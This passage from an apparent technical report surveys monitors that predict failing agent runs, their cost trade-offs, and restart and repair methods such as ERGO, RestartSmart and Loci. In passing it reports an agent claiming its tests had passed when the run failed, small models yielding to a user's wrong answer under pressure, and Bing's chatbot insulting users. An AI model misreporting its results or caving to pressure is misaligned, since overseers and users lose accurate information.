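A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. In *Doomed from the Start* (July 2026), Ruan, Huang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of an agent's first six rounds. Each probe used the activations at the end of the agent's action in that round to predict whether the run would fail. They tested three small models on TextCraft, a crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated shop, with 800 runs for each pairing of model and environment.

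On TextCraft, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B had an AUC of 0.86 after one round. On WebShop, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.59 and reached 0.90 by the third round. The best time to stop therefore differs between agents, and a monitor that checks only once can easily miss it.

However, each additional check can stop more good runs. If two checks each let 98% of good runs through, together they let through 98% when they stop the same good runs but only 96% when they stop different ones. To limit the total loss, Ruan and colleagues tried 46,656 combinations of strictness levels over the six rounds. They chose the combination that saved the most tokens while keeping the required share of good runs on a separate set of tasks. The table shows the percentage of generated tokens saved in the final test.

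| Agent model | TextCraft, keeping 90% of successes | TextCraft, keeping 95% | WebShop, keeping 90% | WebShop, keeping 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2 | 45.0 | 35.9 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7 | 17.2 | 24.7 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3 | 26.8 | 54.9 | 41.5 |

For Llama on WebShop, the six checks together saved 24.7% while keeping 90% of successful runs, compared with 2.8% for the best single check. Token probabilities, reply lengths and error messages were less useful than activations for deciding which runs to stop, and adding them to the probe did not improve the results.

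The paper also works out how much data it takes to promise that a monitor keeps a given share of successes. Suppose the monitor really keeps a share *ρ* of good runs. The chance that it stops none of *n* new good runs is *ρ*ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that it keeps more than *ρ*, this chance must be at most 5%, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *ρ*

Promising that a monitor will keep 95% of successful runs requires testing it on at least 59 successful runs with no false alarms, and promising 99% requires at least 299. Any false alarm raises the number of runs needed. A better monitor does not lower these minimums, so strict promises are hard to check for tasks that rarely succeed.

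The main limits are the need for access to activations and the size of the models tested. The largest had only 7 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the savings carry over to the strongest current models.

### Small monitors that read the record

Other monitors use what the agent produces. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor meant to save energy on laptops that run agents locally. It combines many small decision trees, which use the ten lowest token probabilities at each step, the length of the output and how much the output repeats the previous step. Its AUC was between 0.6 and 0.7 for agents built on 30-billion-parameter Qwen models. It cut wasted energy by 15% to 20% while stopping fewer than 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, but it worked no better than chance for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Wasted energy includes the energy spent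 on good runs that the monitor stopped, so stopping runs too readily could undo the savings.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (*PrefixGuard*, 2026) trained a small network to predict whether a run would fail within a chosen number of further steps. With a nominal limit of 10% false alarms, it caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. Predicting over more steps gave earlier warnings but sometimes caught fewer failures. Two simpler methods caught at least 81% of failures on three of the four benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the runs ended, so stopping the runs then would have saved little.

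FailFast, from August 2026, is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained it on software repairs by Qwen3.6-27B. It reads the problem description, the agent's last eight steps and its latest change to the code. During training it learned to predict the final outcome, and also how many of the initially failing tests the code passed at each step. An alarm requires several warnings, so one odd step doesn't end a run. (The paper pairs FailFast with a restart method called RestartSmart, which the next section covers.)

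Failing runs tend to be long, so a monitor may be doing little more than counting steps. Wang and colleagues therefore compared FailFast with a rule that used only the step count, and with a version of AgentStop that checked at every step. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-27B at two limits on the share of good runs that could be stopped.

| Monitor | Failures caught, 5% limit | Tokens saved, 5% limit | Failures caught, 25% limit | Tokens saved, 25% limit |
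|---|---|---|---|---|
| FailFast | 30.5% | 20.4% | 68.3% | 49.0% |
| AgentStop, adapted | 21.0% | 12.5% | 54.5% | 37.2% |
| Step count | 19.8% | 11.4% | 50.9% | 33.7% |

Counting steps achieved more than half of FailFast's savings at the 5% limit, and AgentStop did barely better than counting steps. For a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, the step count caught as many failures as FailFast (34.7%), but later, so it saved 10.9% of tokens instead of 15.7%. On Gemini 3 Flash, FailFast saved 16.0% of tokens and the step count 12.0%, even though FailFast was not trained on that model's runs. A larger monitor with 4 billion parameters caught no more failures at this limit. Wang and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds on the test runs, which can make all the methods look better than they are, although a check on separate tasks gave nearly the same results.

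These papers use "recall" in opposite senses. In *Doomed from the Start*, it is the share of successful runs that the monitor lets continue, which this report calls success retention. In *PrefixGuard* and *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, it is the share of failing runs that the monitor catches, which this report calls failure capture. The probe in *Doomed from the Start* has 95% recall and FailFast has 30.5%, but they are about equally cautious, because FailFast also keeps about 95% of the successes.

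### What a solved task costs

A large model can also judge the record, but each check costs money. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) compared three such judges for each agent with its own small monitor, also called StopLoss. The monitor averages the scores of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, trained separately on the outcomes of past software repairs. Each copy reads the step count and the last three actions with their results, and gives the probability that the right answer is "abort". The monitor checks at the fifth tool step and every third step after that.

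To set the threshold, Liang and colleagues used the highest score each successful calibration run reached, because a single score above the threshold ends a run. They chose a value that would have stopped at most 5% of those runs and kept it unchanged for the test.

Their main measure is the *cost per retained solve*, which is all spending on agents and monitoring divided by the number of tasks still solved. Suppose stopping avoids a share *g* of the agents' original cost, monitoring adds a share *m* of that cost, and false alarms destroy a share *f* of the successes. The cost per solve then changes by the factor

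(1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *f*)

It falls only if *g* > *m* + *f*. The avoided cost has to exceed the monitoring bill and the lost successes together.

GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 306 of 425 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems, and failed on the other 119. The table compares two monitors, StopLoss and GPT-5.6 Terra as judge. The agent costs for both are calculated from the published percentages.

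| | No monitor | StopLoss | GPT-5.6 Terra as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good runs stopped | 0 | 3 | 32 |
| Failing runs stopped | 0 | 6 | 29 |
| Tasks solved | 306 | 303 | 274 |
| Agent cost | $28.44 | about $26.45 | about $22.40 |
| Monitoring cost | $0 | $0.44 | $12.90 |
| Cost per solved task | 9.3 cents | 8.9 cents | 12.9 cents |

For StopLoss, *g* is about 7.0%, *m* is 1.5% and *f* is 1.0%, so the cost per solve falls by 4.5%. For Terra, *g* is about 21%, but *m* is 45% and *f* is 10.5%, so the cost per solve rises by 38.6%. The two monitors ranked runs almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.622 and 0.623, each averaged over four groups of checks made after similar spending. But each Terra check cost about 0.8 cents, more than 30 times as much as a StopLoss check, while a complete Luna run cost less than 7 cents on average.

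Claude Opus 5 had the highest AUC in the study, 0.747, when it judged Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same benchmark. It stopped 32.3% of the failing runs and 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded, which saved 16.0% of the agents' cost. But its checks cost 44.9% as much as the agents did, so the cost per solve rose by 34.7%. If the checks had been free, the cost per solve would have fallen by about 12%. StopLoss did better in this case, raising the cost by 0.2%, mostly because it stopped no runs.

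A judge can save more money than it costs when the runs are expensive enough. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, using Opus as the judge lowered Sonnet's cost per solve by 26.5%, close to StopLoss's 30.6%.

The 4.5% saving with Luna comes from only about six correctly stopped runs. Across all the Luna runs on Verified, including some outside the 425, StopLoss stopped eight failing runs, three of which accounted for two thirds of the avoided cost. One of its false alarms stopped an agent that was repeatedly trying to recover its terminal but would have gone on to fix the problem. In one failure that StopLoss missed, the agent reported that its tests had passed and that it was ready to finish.

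Judging a policy by cost per solve also means assuming that another task can replace a lost one at the average price. StopLoss saved about $1.55 overall and lost three solved tasks, so it saved roughly 52 cents for each one lost. If a repair is worth more than that to the user and nobody retries the lost tasks, the policy loses money by the rule at the start of this section, even though the cost per solve fell.

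### Why a threshold may not transfer

With Luna on SWE-bench Pro, the same StopLoss threshold stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded and 30 of the 69 that would have failed. That is a false-alarm rate of 27.8%, compared with 1.0% on Verified and a calibration target of 5%. The AUC hardly changed (0.614 against 0.622), so checking it would not have revealed the increase in false alarms.

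Most of the increase in false alarms on Pro probably comes from higher scores on good runs. If all scores rise together, the AUC can stay the same while a fixed threshold stops many more runs. Longer runs may also contribute, but probably less. Successful Luna runs had a median of 16 tool steps on Pro and 13 on Verified, which gives StopLoss four chances to raise a false alarm instead of three. If three independent checks stop 1.0% of good runs, a fourth raises this only to about 1.3%, though some runs are much longer than the median.

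The cost per solve still fell by 24.2%, compared with 4.5% on Verified. Total spending fell by about 45%, but the agent solved 28% fewer tasks. From the paper's cost figures, I estimate that this saved about 27 cents per lost task, roughly half as much as on Verified. So this setting was the worse bargain for anyone who needed the lost tasks done, even though its reported saving was larger.

A threshold therefore needs a new test whenever the tasks or the agent change. The test has to count the successful runs that the monitor would have stopped, because neither the AUC nor the error rate per check gives that number.

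### When the alarm leads to a correction

A system can correct the agent and let it continue instead of ending the run. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Intervention Paradox* that such corrections can do harm even when the failure predictions are accurate. They trained a small model as a critic, and it reached an AUC of 0.94 on steps from tasks it had not seen. When the critic predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

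On HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64.0% to 38.5% with the least harmful version. GLM-4.7's rate stayed at about 70%, and Qwen-3-8B's fell by at least 2.3 percentage points.

To explain this, Vasudev and colleagues compare each task with and without the critic. If *p* is the share of tasks that fail without it, *r* the share of those that it rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it ruins, the success rate changes by

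*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

The success rate rises only if *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*). In one set of 100 Qwen runs, 42 tasks failed without the critic. With it, 7 of those tasks succeeded, but 11 of the other 58 failed, so *r* was 16.7%, *d* was 19.0% and the threshold was 53%. Since *p* was only 42%, the critic lowered the success rate. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, a pilot estimated the threshold at 82% and Qwen's failure rate at 89%. In the full test, the critic raised Qwen's success rate from 5.8% to as much as 8.6%.

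The formula has to hold, because it is only a count of outcomes. Without a restart, *r* is zero, so stopping can never raise the success rate, and any benefit has to come from lower costs.

The experiment gives weaker support to the broader claim that accurate prediction matters little. An accurate critic would leave good runs alone, so *d* would be close to zero and every rescue would be a gain. The paper's estimate for a perfect critic is an improvement of 4.0 to 7.7 points. The actual critic intervened at least three times on 78 of the 100 Qwen tasks. The agent failed only 42 tasks when working alone, so the critic must have intervened repeatedly on at least 36 of the 58 that the agent could solve.

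In another comparison, Qwen scored 51% with the critic, 49% with random interventions at the same rate, and 57% without either. Raising the alarm threshold did not restore the score to 57%. The critic's AUC of 0.94 was measured on recorded steps and was evidently a poor guide to how well it would perform when it had to act. In all the ruined runs, the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps, before the critic had much evidence to judge from.

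Chance may also explain some of the ruined Qwen runs. According to the paper, choosing the better of two complete runs would raise Qwen's success rate by 11 points. So running the agent twice with no intervention would appear to rescue about 11 tasks in 100 and ruin about as many. MiniMax's drop of more than 25 points is far too large to be chance. The share of its runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, because repeated rollbacks used up its limit of 15 steps.

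The experiment shows that a critic with a high AUC on recorded steps isn't necessarily safe to use live, and that corrections can themselves cause failures. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in software repair. With feedback from Claude Sonnet 4, the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 48.2% to 52.4%, but that of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B fell from 66.6% to 63.4%.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention, before using it. This would detect a collapse like MiniMax's. But with Qwen's variation between runs, chance alone gives the difference on 50 tasks a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points, so a 50-task pilot can't reliably detect a loss of three points.

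### Conversations without a pass or fail test

An ordinary conversation has no test suite to label it a success or a failure, but its outcome can serve as the label. Baidya and colleagues trained their monitor on past outcomes. For customer-support chats, failure mostly meant that the problem remained unresolved. For appointment bookings it meant a breakdown, and for donation chats it meant that the other person didn't agree to give.

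The monitor is trained on conversations labeled only by how they ended. It learns to give each turn a risk score and a weight, so that the weighted scores predict the outcome. During a live conversation, it combines the few highest weighted scores so far with a prediction based on the whole history, so a single turn with a high weighted score can trigger an alarm.

With a simple alarm threshold, this monitor's best accuracy on customer support was 81.3%, compared with 69.5% for a version that didn't weight the turns. The figures were 79.7% and 68.9% on appointment bookings, and 67.6% and 64.7% on the donation chats, though that last difference could be due to chance. Asking GPT-5.2 cost between 1,103 and 3,749 times as much per decision. An operator can choose how much to value accuracy over an early alarm without retraining the monitor.

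The labels limit what such a monitor can learn. They can miss a failure, as with the tenant who trusts a wrong deadline. They can also record a failure when nothing has gone wrong for the person, as they do in the donation chats when someone politely declines.

The method of setting a threshold carries over from coding agents to chats, but the measured savings don't. A company can take the highest score from each complete good conversation, use those scores to set the threshold, and test it on new conversations. To promise that 95% of good conversations will go uninterrupted, it needs at least 59 reliably labelled good ones. It also needs to test the threshold again when users start bringing different problems.

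An alarm in a chat can suggest that the user check a figure or start again with a summary, instead of ending the conversation. A user who ignores a mistaken suggestion loses a few seconds instead of an hour's work. A high *f* therefore does less harm, so a chat product can use a lower alarm threshold than a system that stops runs automatically.

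## Restarting, rolling back and repairing

An alarm helps only if the response to it works better than letting the run continue, and that depends on how much of the old run is kept. The user or the software can keep everything and add a correction, or start again from the user's messages, a summary, the work produced so far, or nothing. Keeping more of the run leaves less work to redo but also retains more of whatever went wrong.

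### Telling the model to ignore a mistake

The simplest repair leaves the history in place and adds an instruction. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested this repair on conversations where a user had argued for a wrong answer. Seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters answered 500 questions from each of two multiple-choice tests. A simulated user pushed one wrong option more and more insistently, then withdrew. Shnaidman compared the probability each model gave that option afterwards with the probability it gave in a conversation without pressure.

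For Mistral 7B on the harder test, the probability of the wrong option rose from 9% without pressure to 92% under pressure, and was still 75% after the user asked the model to ignore the earlier messages. The table shows how many of the 14 model-test pairs returned to normal after each repair. A pair counted only if it came close to its results without pressure on five measures, including accuracy, which had to be within one percentage point.

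| Repair | Pairings restored (of 14) |
|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the earlier messages | 2 |
| User admits having been wrong | 2 |
| System instruction warns about the earlier messages | 2 |
| Model checks its own answer | 3 |
| Neutral summary replaces the history | 11 |
| Rebuilt statement of the task replaces the history | 12 |
| Software deletes the history | 14 |

The repair in the last row was bound to work, because deleting the pressure recreates the comparison conversation almost exactly. Deleting only part of the pressure was much less effective. In five pairings with a strong effect, the wrong option's probability was 46 percentage points higher with the full history, and still 28 points higher after Shnaidman removed the most insistent messages. The excess disappeared only when all the pressure was deleted.

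Giving the model evidence worked far better than giving it instructions. When Shnaidman left the history in place but added trusted information about the question, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%. That information came from the tests' own answer keys, so 92.9% is an upper limit. Still, a user who can paste in the text of the relevant statute may not need to restart.

The strong 2026 models that Tack and colleagues tested usually accepted an explicit correction, so these results probably overstate the problem for current products. The effect also varied among the small models. On a test of common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-14B recovered to within four points of its normal score after a simple request to ignore the pressure.

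### What to carry into a new conversation

Restarting with only the user's messages removes the model's earlier mistakes along with its earlier work. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), GPT-4o attributed roughly 70% to 90% of wrong final answers to the model's previous replies. That figure relies on one model's judgement after the fact, but it explains why dropping the replies often helps.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) compares several ways of restarting on the piece-by-piece tasks of Laban and Hayashi. It also introduces AC3, in which a separate model first reads only the user's messages and writes a specification of the task. The model then compares the assistant's earlier work with that specification. If it finds a problem, the specification and a short account of the work it judged correct replace the conversation. The table shows the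 results for GPT-5.4 mini on 107 database tasks.

| What the model had to work with | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.1% |
| Faithful summary of the history | 47.7% to 53.3% |
| User's messages joined into one | 63.6% |
| User's messages, without the replies | 69.2% |
| AC3's specification and approved work | 75.7% |

AC3's lead over using the full history is too large to be chance, but its lead over using only the user messages is just seven conversations. AC3 also needs two or three extra model calls for every turn it analyzes.

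The summary did no better than the full history. The summarizing model was told to preserve the content, and it flagged none of the assistant's errors in 340 summaries, so wrong guesses carried over into the summaries.

One-sentence summaries of the model's replies did well in the real conversations studied by Huang and colleagues. This method kept the user's messages in full, and real conversations probably contain fewer wrong guesses for a summary to pass on. Keeping only the most recent exchange also often worked about as well as keeping the full history, but deleting everything before the latest message lowered quality substantially.

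The ranking of these methods changes when an agent uses tools. In a test where a customer-service agent diagnoses phone problems, three 2026 models solved between 68% and 79% of the tasks with the full history and none with only the user's messages. The results of the agent's checks appeared only on its own side of the conversation, so without them it repeated the same checks until it ran out of steps. AC3's most cautious version, which also recorded the results it had seen, solved 58% to 72%. No version of AC3 beat the full history. With 19 tasks run three times each, chance could explain AC3's lower scores but not the drop to zero when the agent had only the user's messages.

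### ERGO: restarting when uncertainty jumps

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, combined a restart from the user's messages with an automatic trigger. The trigger uses token entropy, the measure of uncertainty described earlier. If *e*ᵢ is the entropy at the *i*th of *n* tokens, the average for the reply at turn *t* is

*E*ₜ = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) / *n*

ERGO restarts the conversation when this average rises by more than a threshold *τ* from one turn to the next:

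*E*ₜ − *E*ₜ₋₁ > *τ*

The threshold for GPT-4.1 was 0.2, so a rise in its average from 0.35 to 0.60 would trigger a restart. The same rise of 0.25 would not trigger one for GPT-4o, whose threshold was 0.3.

To set the thresholds, Khalid and colleagues measured the rises in entropy on about 80 pieces of math problems. They picked a percentile close to the model's success rate on whole problems. GPT-4.1 solves about 90% of whole problems, so only the largest 10% of rises would trigger a restart. This is a rule of thumb, because success on whole problems does not measure how often a model gets lost in conversation.

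A restart has three steps:

1. The model rewrites all the user's messages so far as a single prompt.
2. A new copy of the model answers that prompt without seeing the old conversation.
3. The conversation continues from the new prompt and answer.

Khalid and colleagues tested five models on five of Laban and Hayashi's six tasks. The table gives average scores on a scale of 0 to 100, calculated from the published results for each task.

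| Model | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn | One piece per turn, with ERGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 28.8 | 50.9 |
| Phi-4 | 64.6 | 36.4 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8 | 44.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 51.4 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.6 | 56.2 | 77.0 |

On these figures, ERGO recovers most of what the models lose when the pieces arrive one at a time. Khalid and colleagues report an average improvement of 56.6%. But they ran only the last column themselves and took the others from Laban and Hayashi. For the three OpenAI models, the restarts were also too rare to explain the gains. GPT-4o restarted about once every 51 pieces, and a conversation has about six pieces, so at most 12% of its conversations contained a restart. Even if every restart had turned a certain failure into a success, its average would have risen by only 12 points, but it rose by 22.7. Restarts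 could have added at most 16 points for GPT-4.1, which rose by 20.8, and at most 21 points for GPT-4o-mini, which rose by 27.5. Some other difference between the two experiments must have raised the scores.

Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B restarted about once per conversation, so their gains could come from restarting itself rather than from its timing. A smaller experiment with Llama compared triggers under the same conditions, with 50 questions per task. On database queries, ERGO raised accuracy by 40.0 points with 96 restarts, while restarting after every fifth piece raised it by 26.1 points with 44 restarts. The number of restarts could explain that difference. On calls to outside programs, ERGO restarted less often than either the fixed or random method but gained 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for fixed restarts and 4.5 for random ones. Restarting at every rise in entropy, however small, did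 no better than using the threshold. These results suggest that timing matters somewhat, at least for one small model.

A test on a newer model gives the trigger less support. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, a version of ERGO raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 15.8% to 43.9% on Python functions and from 4.0% to 12.0% on database queries. Simply joining the user's messages into one raised accuracy to 68.4% and 32.0%. The test used about 20 conversations per task, chosen because the model usually failed them.

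ERGO also depends on token probabilities, which OpenAI provided for only the 20 most likely tokens. Its new prompt contains only what the user wrote, so it leaves out any draft by the model that the user wants to revise.

### RestartSmart: keeping the edits but not the reasoning

An unfinished attempt at software repair leaves behind both text and changes to the code. RestartSmart, which Wang and colleagues presented in August 2026 together with the FailFast monitor, passes only the code changes to the next attempt.

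The agent may be halfway through an edit when FailFast raises an alarm, so the software lets the run continue until the agent has made another edit and then gone five steps without one. It then saves all the changes to existing files as an *overlay*, a set of edits that the new agent can switch on and off.

The new agent is the same model, and it starts with the original task, an untouched copy of the code and none of the old conversation. It can view, apply or remove the earlier agent's saved edits with separate commands. It also gets a note that the earlier attempt was stopped because it seemed unlikely to finish, and that the edits may be right, incomplete or wrong. Its instructions are to reproduce the reported fault before applying them.

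Wang and colleagues first considered giving the new agent a written summary of the old attempt. They noticed that long summaries anchored it to the same faulty reasoning, so they left out all the old text. Their experiments compare the overlay with a *cold restart*, in which the new agent receives only the original task. They did not publish measurements comparing the overlay with summaries. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a target of stopping at most 25% of good runs. Extra tokens are counted after subtracting those saved by stopping early.

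| Agent model | No monitor | Cold restart | RestartSmart | Extra tokens, cold restart | Extra tokens, RestartSmart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2 | 49.8 | 52.0 | 12.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6 | 66.8 | 71.8 | 18.2% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.2 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 9.8% | 36.9% |

The cold restart achieved so little in the Qwen3.6-27B row because it lost almost as many runs as it rescued. FailFast stopped 194 of 500 runs, of which 80 would have succeeded and 114 would have failed. The cold restart rescued 23 of the failures but lost 22 of the successes. RestartSmart rescued 33 failures and lost only 7 successes.

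Of the 194 stopped runs, continuing would have solved 80, a cold restart solved 81, and a restart with the old edits solved 106. So as a group, these runs did not meet this report's definition of unrecoverable, even though most would have failed if continued. Restarting helped only because the new agent could reuse the old work.

The gain requires a lot of extra tokens. At a stricter target of 10%, RestartSmart solved 69.8% of the problems using 30.3% more tokens. The old agent uses some of those extra tokens to finish its edits, but when it was cut off immediately, the restart failed on 18.8% of the stopped runs that would have succeeded, up from 8.8%.

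For Qwen3.6-27B, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement over no monitor runs from 2.8 to 7.6 percentage points, and the advantage over a cold restart is also statistically significant. For the other two models, the advantage over a cold restart could be due to chance. The 500 runs come from only 100 problems, each attempted five times, so the uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than these tests suggest.

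An overlay suits code because the new agent can run the program and see whether the old edits work. But half a legal opinion is text that the new agent has no quick way to test, so handing it over could anchor the agent just as a summary does.

### Loci: finding the constraint that the assistant misread

A restart throws away good information along with bad, so Li and colleagues recommend removing history selectively. That requires knowing which part is wrong.

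*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes Loci, a method that treats a conversation as a search through a fixed list of things the user might want. After each exchange, the assistant records a constraint that rules out some of the items. Eventually it proposes one of the remaining items, and if the user rejects it, Loci looks for a constraint that may have ruled out the right answer.

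Loci starts from an assumed reliability *ρ*, the chance that any one constraint is correct. Suppose candidate *x* meets *m* of the recorded constraints and breaks *k* of them. In the simplest version, its weight is

*w*(*x*) = *ρ*ᵐ (1 − *ρ*)ᵏ

If *x* is what the user wants, then every constraint it breaks must be a mistake. Mistakes are assumed to be rare, so each broken constraint makes the candidate less likely. Dividing each weight by the total for all candidates except the rejected one gives the belief *b*(*x*), the estimated chance that the user wants *x*. (The full version also takes into account that some candidates or mistakes are more likely than others.)

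The *corruption score* of a constraint is the sum of *b*(*x*) over all the candidates it excludes. It estimates the chance that the constraint has excluded what the user wants. Loci takes the constraint with the highest score and compares it with two thresholds:

- Below the lower threshold, it *keeps* the constraints and lets the assistant carry on.
- Between the two, it *verifies* the constraint by asking the user.
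- At or above the upper threshold, it *masks* the constraint, which means removing it without asking.

It then repeats this for the remaining constraints before the assistant resumes.

Suppose a user wants a nonstop flight for under $300 that leaves no earlier than 6 p.m. The assistant misreads the last requirement and records "before 6 p.m." It proposes flight A, the only one that meets all three recorded constraints, and the user rejects it. With *ρ* = 0.9, the other flights get these weights:

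| Flight | Departure | Stops | Price | Recorded constraints it breaks | Weight | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 p.m. | 0 | $240 | None | Rejected | 0% |
| B | 7 p.m. | 0 | $280 | Departure | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 82% |
| C | 8 p.m. | 1 | $210 | Departure, nonstop | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 9% |
| D | 1 p.m. | 1 | $340 | Nonstop, price | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 9% |

The departure constraint excludes B and C, so its score is 91%. The nonstop constraint excludes C and D and scores 18%. The price constraint excludes only D and scores 9%. With thresholds of 30% and 80%, Loci masks the departure constraint and keeps the others. The assistant then proposes flight B, the only remaining flight that fits.

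If flight D cost $290, it would break only the nonstop constraint. The departure and nonstop constraints would then tie at 53%, and Loci would ask the user to confirm one of them. If a fifth flight met all three recorded constraints, its weight would be 0.729, and the departure score would drop to 11%. Loci would keep everything and let the assistant propose that flight next, because a rejection does not always mean the assistant misread something.

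### How much selective repair saves

Morosini and colleagues tested Loci on guessing games in which Llama 3.1 8B played both sides. As the assistant, it asked yes-or-no questions in its own words to identify an animal, food, object or place from a list of 21 to 37. It made mistakes without any being planted, and repair began after a wrong guess. The researchers also tested Loci on dialogues about hotels, restaurants and attractions, where they deliberately changed some of the recorded requirements. The table shows the average number of further questions, checks and wrong guesses before the assistant got the right answer.

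| Repair | Guessing games | Booking dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, remembering only the rejected guess | 41.84 | 3.17 |
| Verify constraints, latest first | 20.17 | 3.54 |
| Loci, always verify | 11.97 | 3.22 |
| Loci, always mask | 11.10 | 2.13 |
| Loci, with both thresholds | 8.14 | 2.63 |

In the games, Loci with both thresholds needed about a fifth as many interactions as restarting. The ratio was similar with Qwen3-8B, where Loci needed 9.86 interactions and restarting needed 47.57. Restarting took more interactions partly because the new game could go wrong in the same way. With Qwen, 18 of the 87 failed games reached the limit of 100 interactions without a right answer.

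The gap nearly disappeared in the booking dialogues. A failed dialogue contained only about two and a half exchanges with requirements, so restarting discarded little. The simulated user also answered every new question correctly, so masking a suspect constraint and asking again was more efficient than verifying it first.

The result was reversed in a test with 200 bird species, where restarting took 428 interactions on average and Loci took 20.5. The experiment kept adding errors at the same rate during the repair, so restarting meant going through a long series of questions again with the same risk of error.

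The restart in these tests discards the user's answers as well as the assistant's record of them. ERGO and AC3 keep the user's words, but the baselines here do not include a restart that rereads them. The 41.84 therefore reflects a restart that keeps almost nothing. Verification was also always reliable in these tests, whereas a real user can misunderstand the question or forget an earlier answer.

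Loci needs a finite list of possibilities that includes the right one, which is available for flights and hotel rooms but not for an essay or a business plan. The user's goal also has to stay the same. If a user who asked for Manhattan now wants Brooklyn and rejects a Manhattan restaurant, Loci would treat the rejection as evidence that it had misread the original request. Its thresholds came from other failed games of the same kind, so developers would have to collect failed conversations from a new product before using Loci there.

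### Models as judges of their own failed conversations

A simpler alternative is to ask the model where it went wrong. Morosini and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the record of each failed game, including the questions and answers, the candidates left after each one, and the rejected guesses. Llama ranked the constraints by how likely they were to be wrong, and the software checked them in that order.

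Repair took 21.19 interactions on average with Llama's ranking and 12.47 with Loci's. Llama's ranking was hardly better than chance, since verifying constraints in random order took 21.88 interactions in the main comparison. Llama had also made the mistakes itself, and whatever misled it the first time could mislead it again. A stronger model might do better, but the experiments did not include one.

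Using a separate reviewer doesn't necessarily solve this. AC3's first step normally hides the assistant's replies from the model that writes the specification. When that model could read them, GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on math, from 53% to 11% on Python functions and from 32% to 8% on database queries. Without any review, the scores were 60%, 16% and 4%, so a review that could read the replies was worse than none on math and Python. Telling the reviewer to rely only on what the user had said did not bring the scores back to their level with the replies hidden. Each figure comes from one run on about 20 hard conversations, but the drops are large and occur on all three tasks.

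For the same reason, when users follow Laban and Hayashi's advice to restart with a summary, it is probably safer to copy their own messages into the new conversation and ask for the summary there than to ask for it in the old one.

AC3 does not pinpoint errors either. When researchers planted one false and one true statement in each of 126 conversations, it removed the false one 97.6% of the time, but it also removed most of the true ones. In unaltered conversations, it kept only 5 of 66 tested passages. Its success comes from rebuilding the request, and it cannot be relied on to keep useful paragraphs from the old conversation.

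### When each choice fits

Keeping the full history makes sense when the user can name the mistake and supply evidence, such as a document or a failing test. It is also the safest choice when the history holds tool results that exist nowhere else. If an agent must restart, it first needs to save those results in a file or a state record, like the exact summaries in Şenol's experiment.

Restarting from the user's messages suits tasks that those messages fully describe. One way to check is to ask whether a stranger could do the task after reading only those messages. A stranger could solve the snowball problem this way, for instance.

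If the user has accepted decisions that appear only in the model's replies, the new conversation also needs a summary that lists those decisions separately from the user's requirements. An automatic summary of the whole conversation is the weakest option after the model has guessed wrong.

The work product is worth carrying over when the new agent can test it. If the tests are good, the best version to hand over is usually the last one that passed them, as in Ma and colleagues' verification gate. Without tests, the new agent should be able to ignore the old work.

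Selective repair like that in Loci suits booking, product search and similar services, where the software already stores each requirement separately. Discarding everything is reasonable when the task is short or easy to restate, as in Adnan and Kuhn's debugging restarts. In a long search, it also discards every correct answer the user has given.

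## Limits, reminders and endings in chat products

Companies that run chatbots can also stop a conversation too early or let it go wrong, but in their case a person is waiting for the next reply. Some have capped the length of conversations. Others add reminders, switch models partway through or let the model end the chat. The main evidence on these measures comes from the companies' own announcements, few of which include results.

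### Bing's five-turn limit

Microsoft introduced a chatbot in its search engine Bing on February 7, 2023. Microsoft said that most early users responded well, but according to Fortune (2023), the chatbot insulted others or professed its love for them. On February 15, Microsoft wrote in its blog series *The new Bing & Edge* that Bing could become repetitive or adopt the wrong tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. It suggested that this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Only the first cause depends directly on length, since a user can be hostile from the first message.

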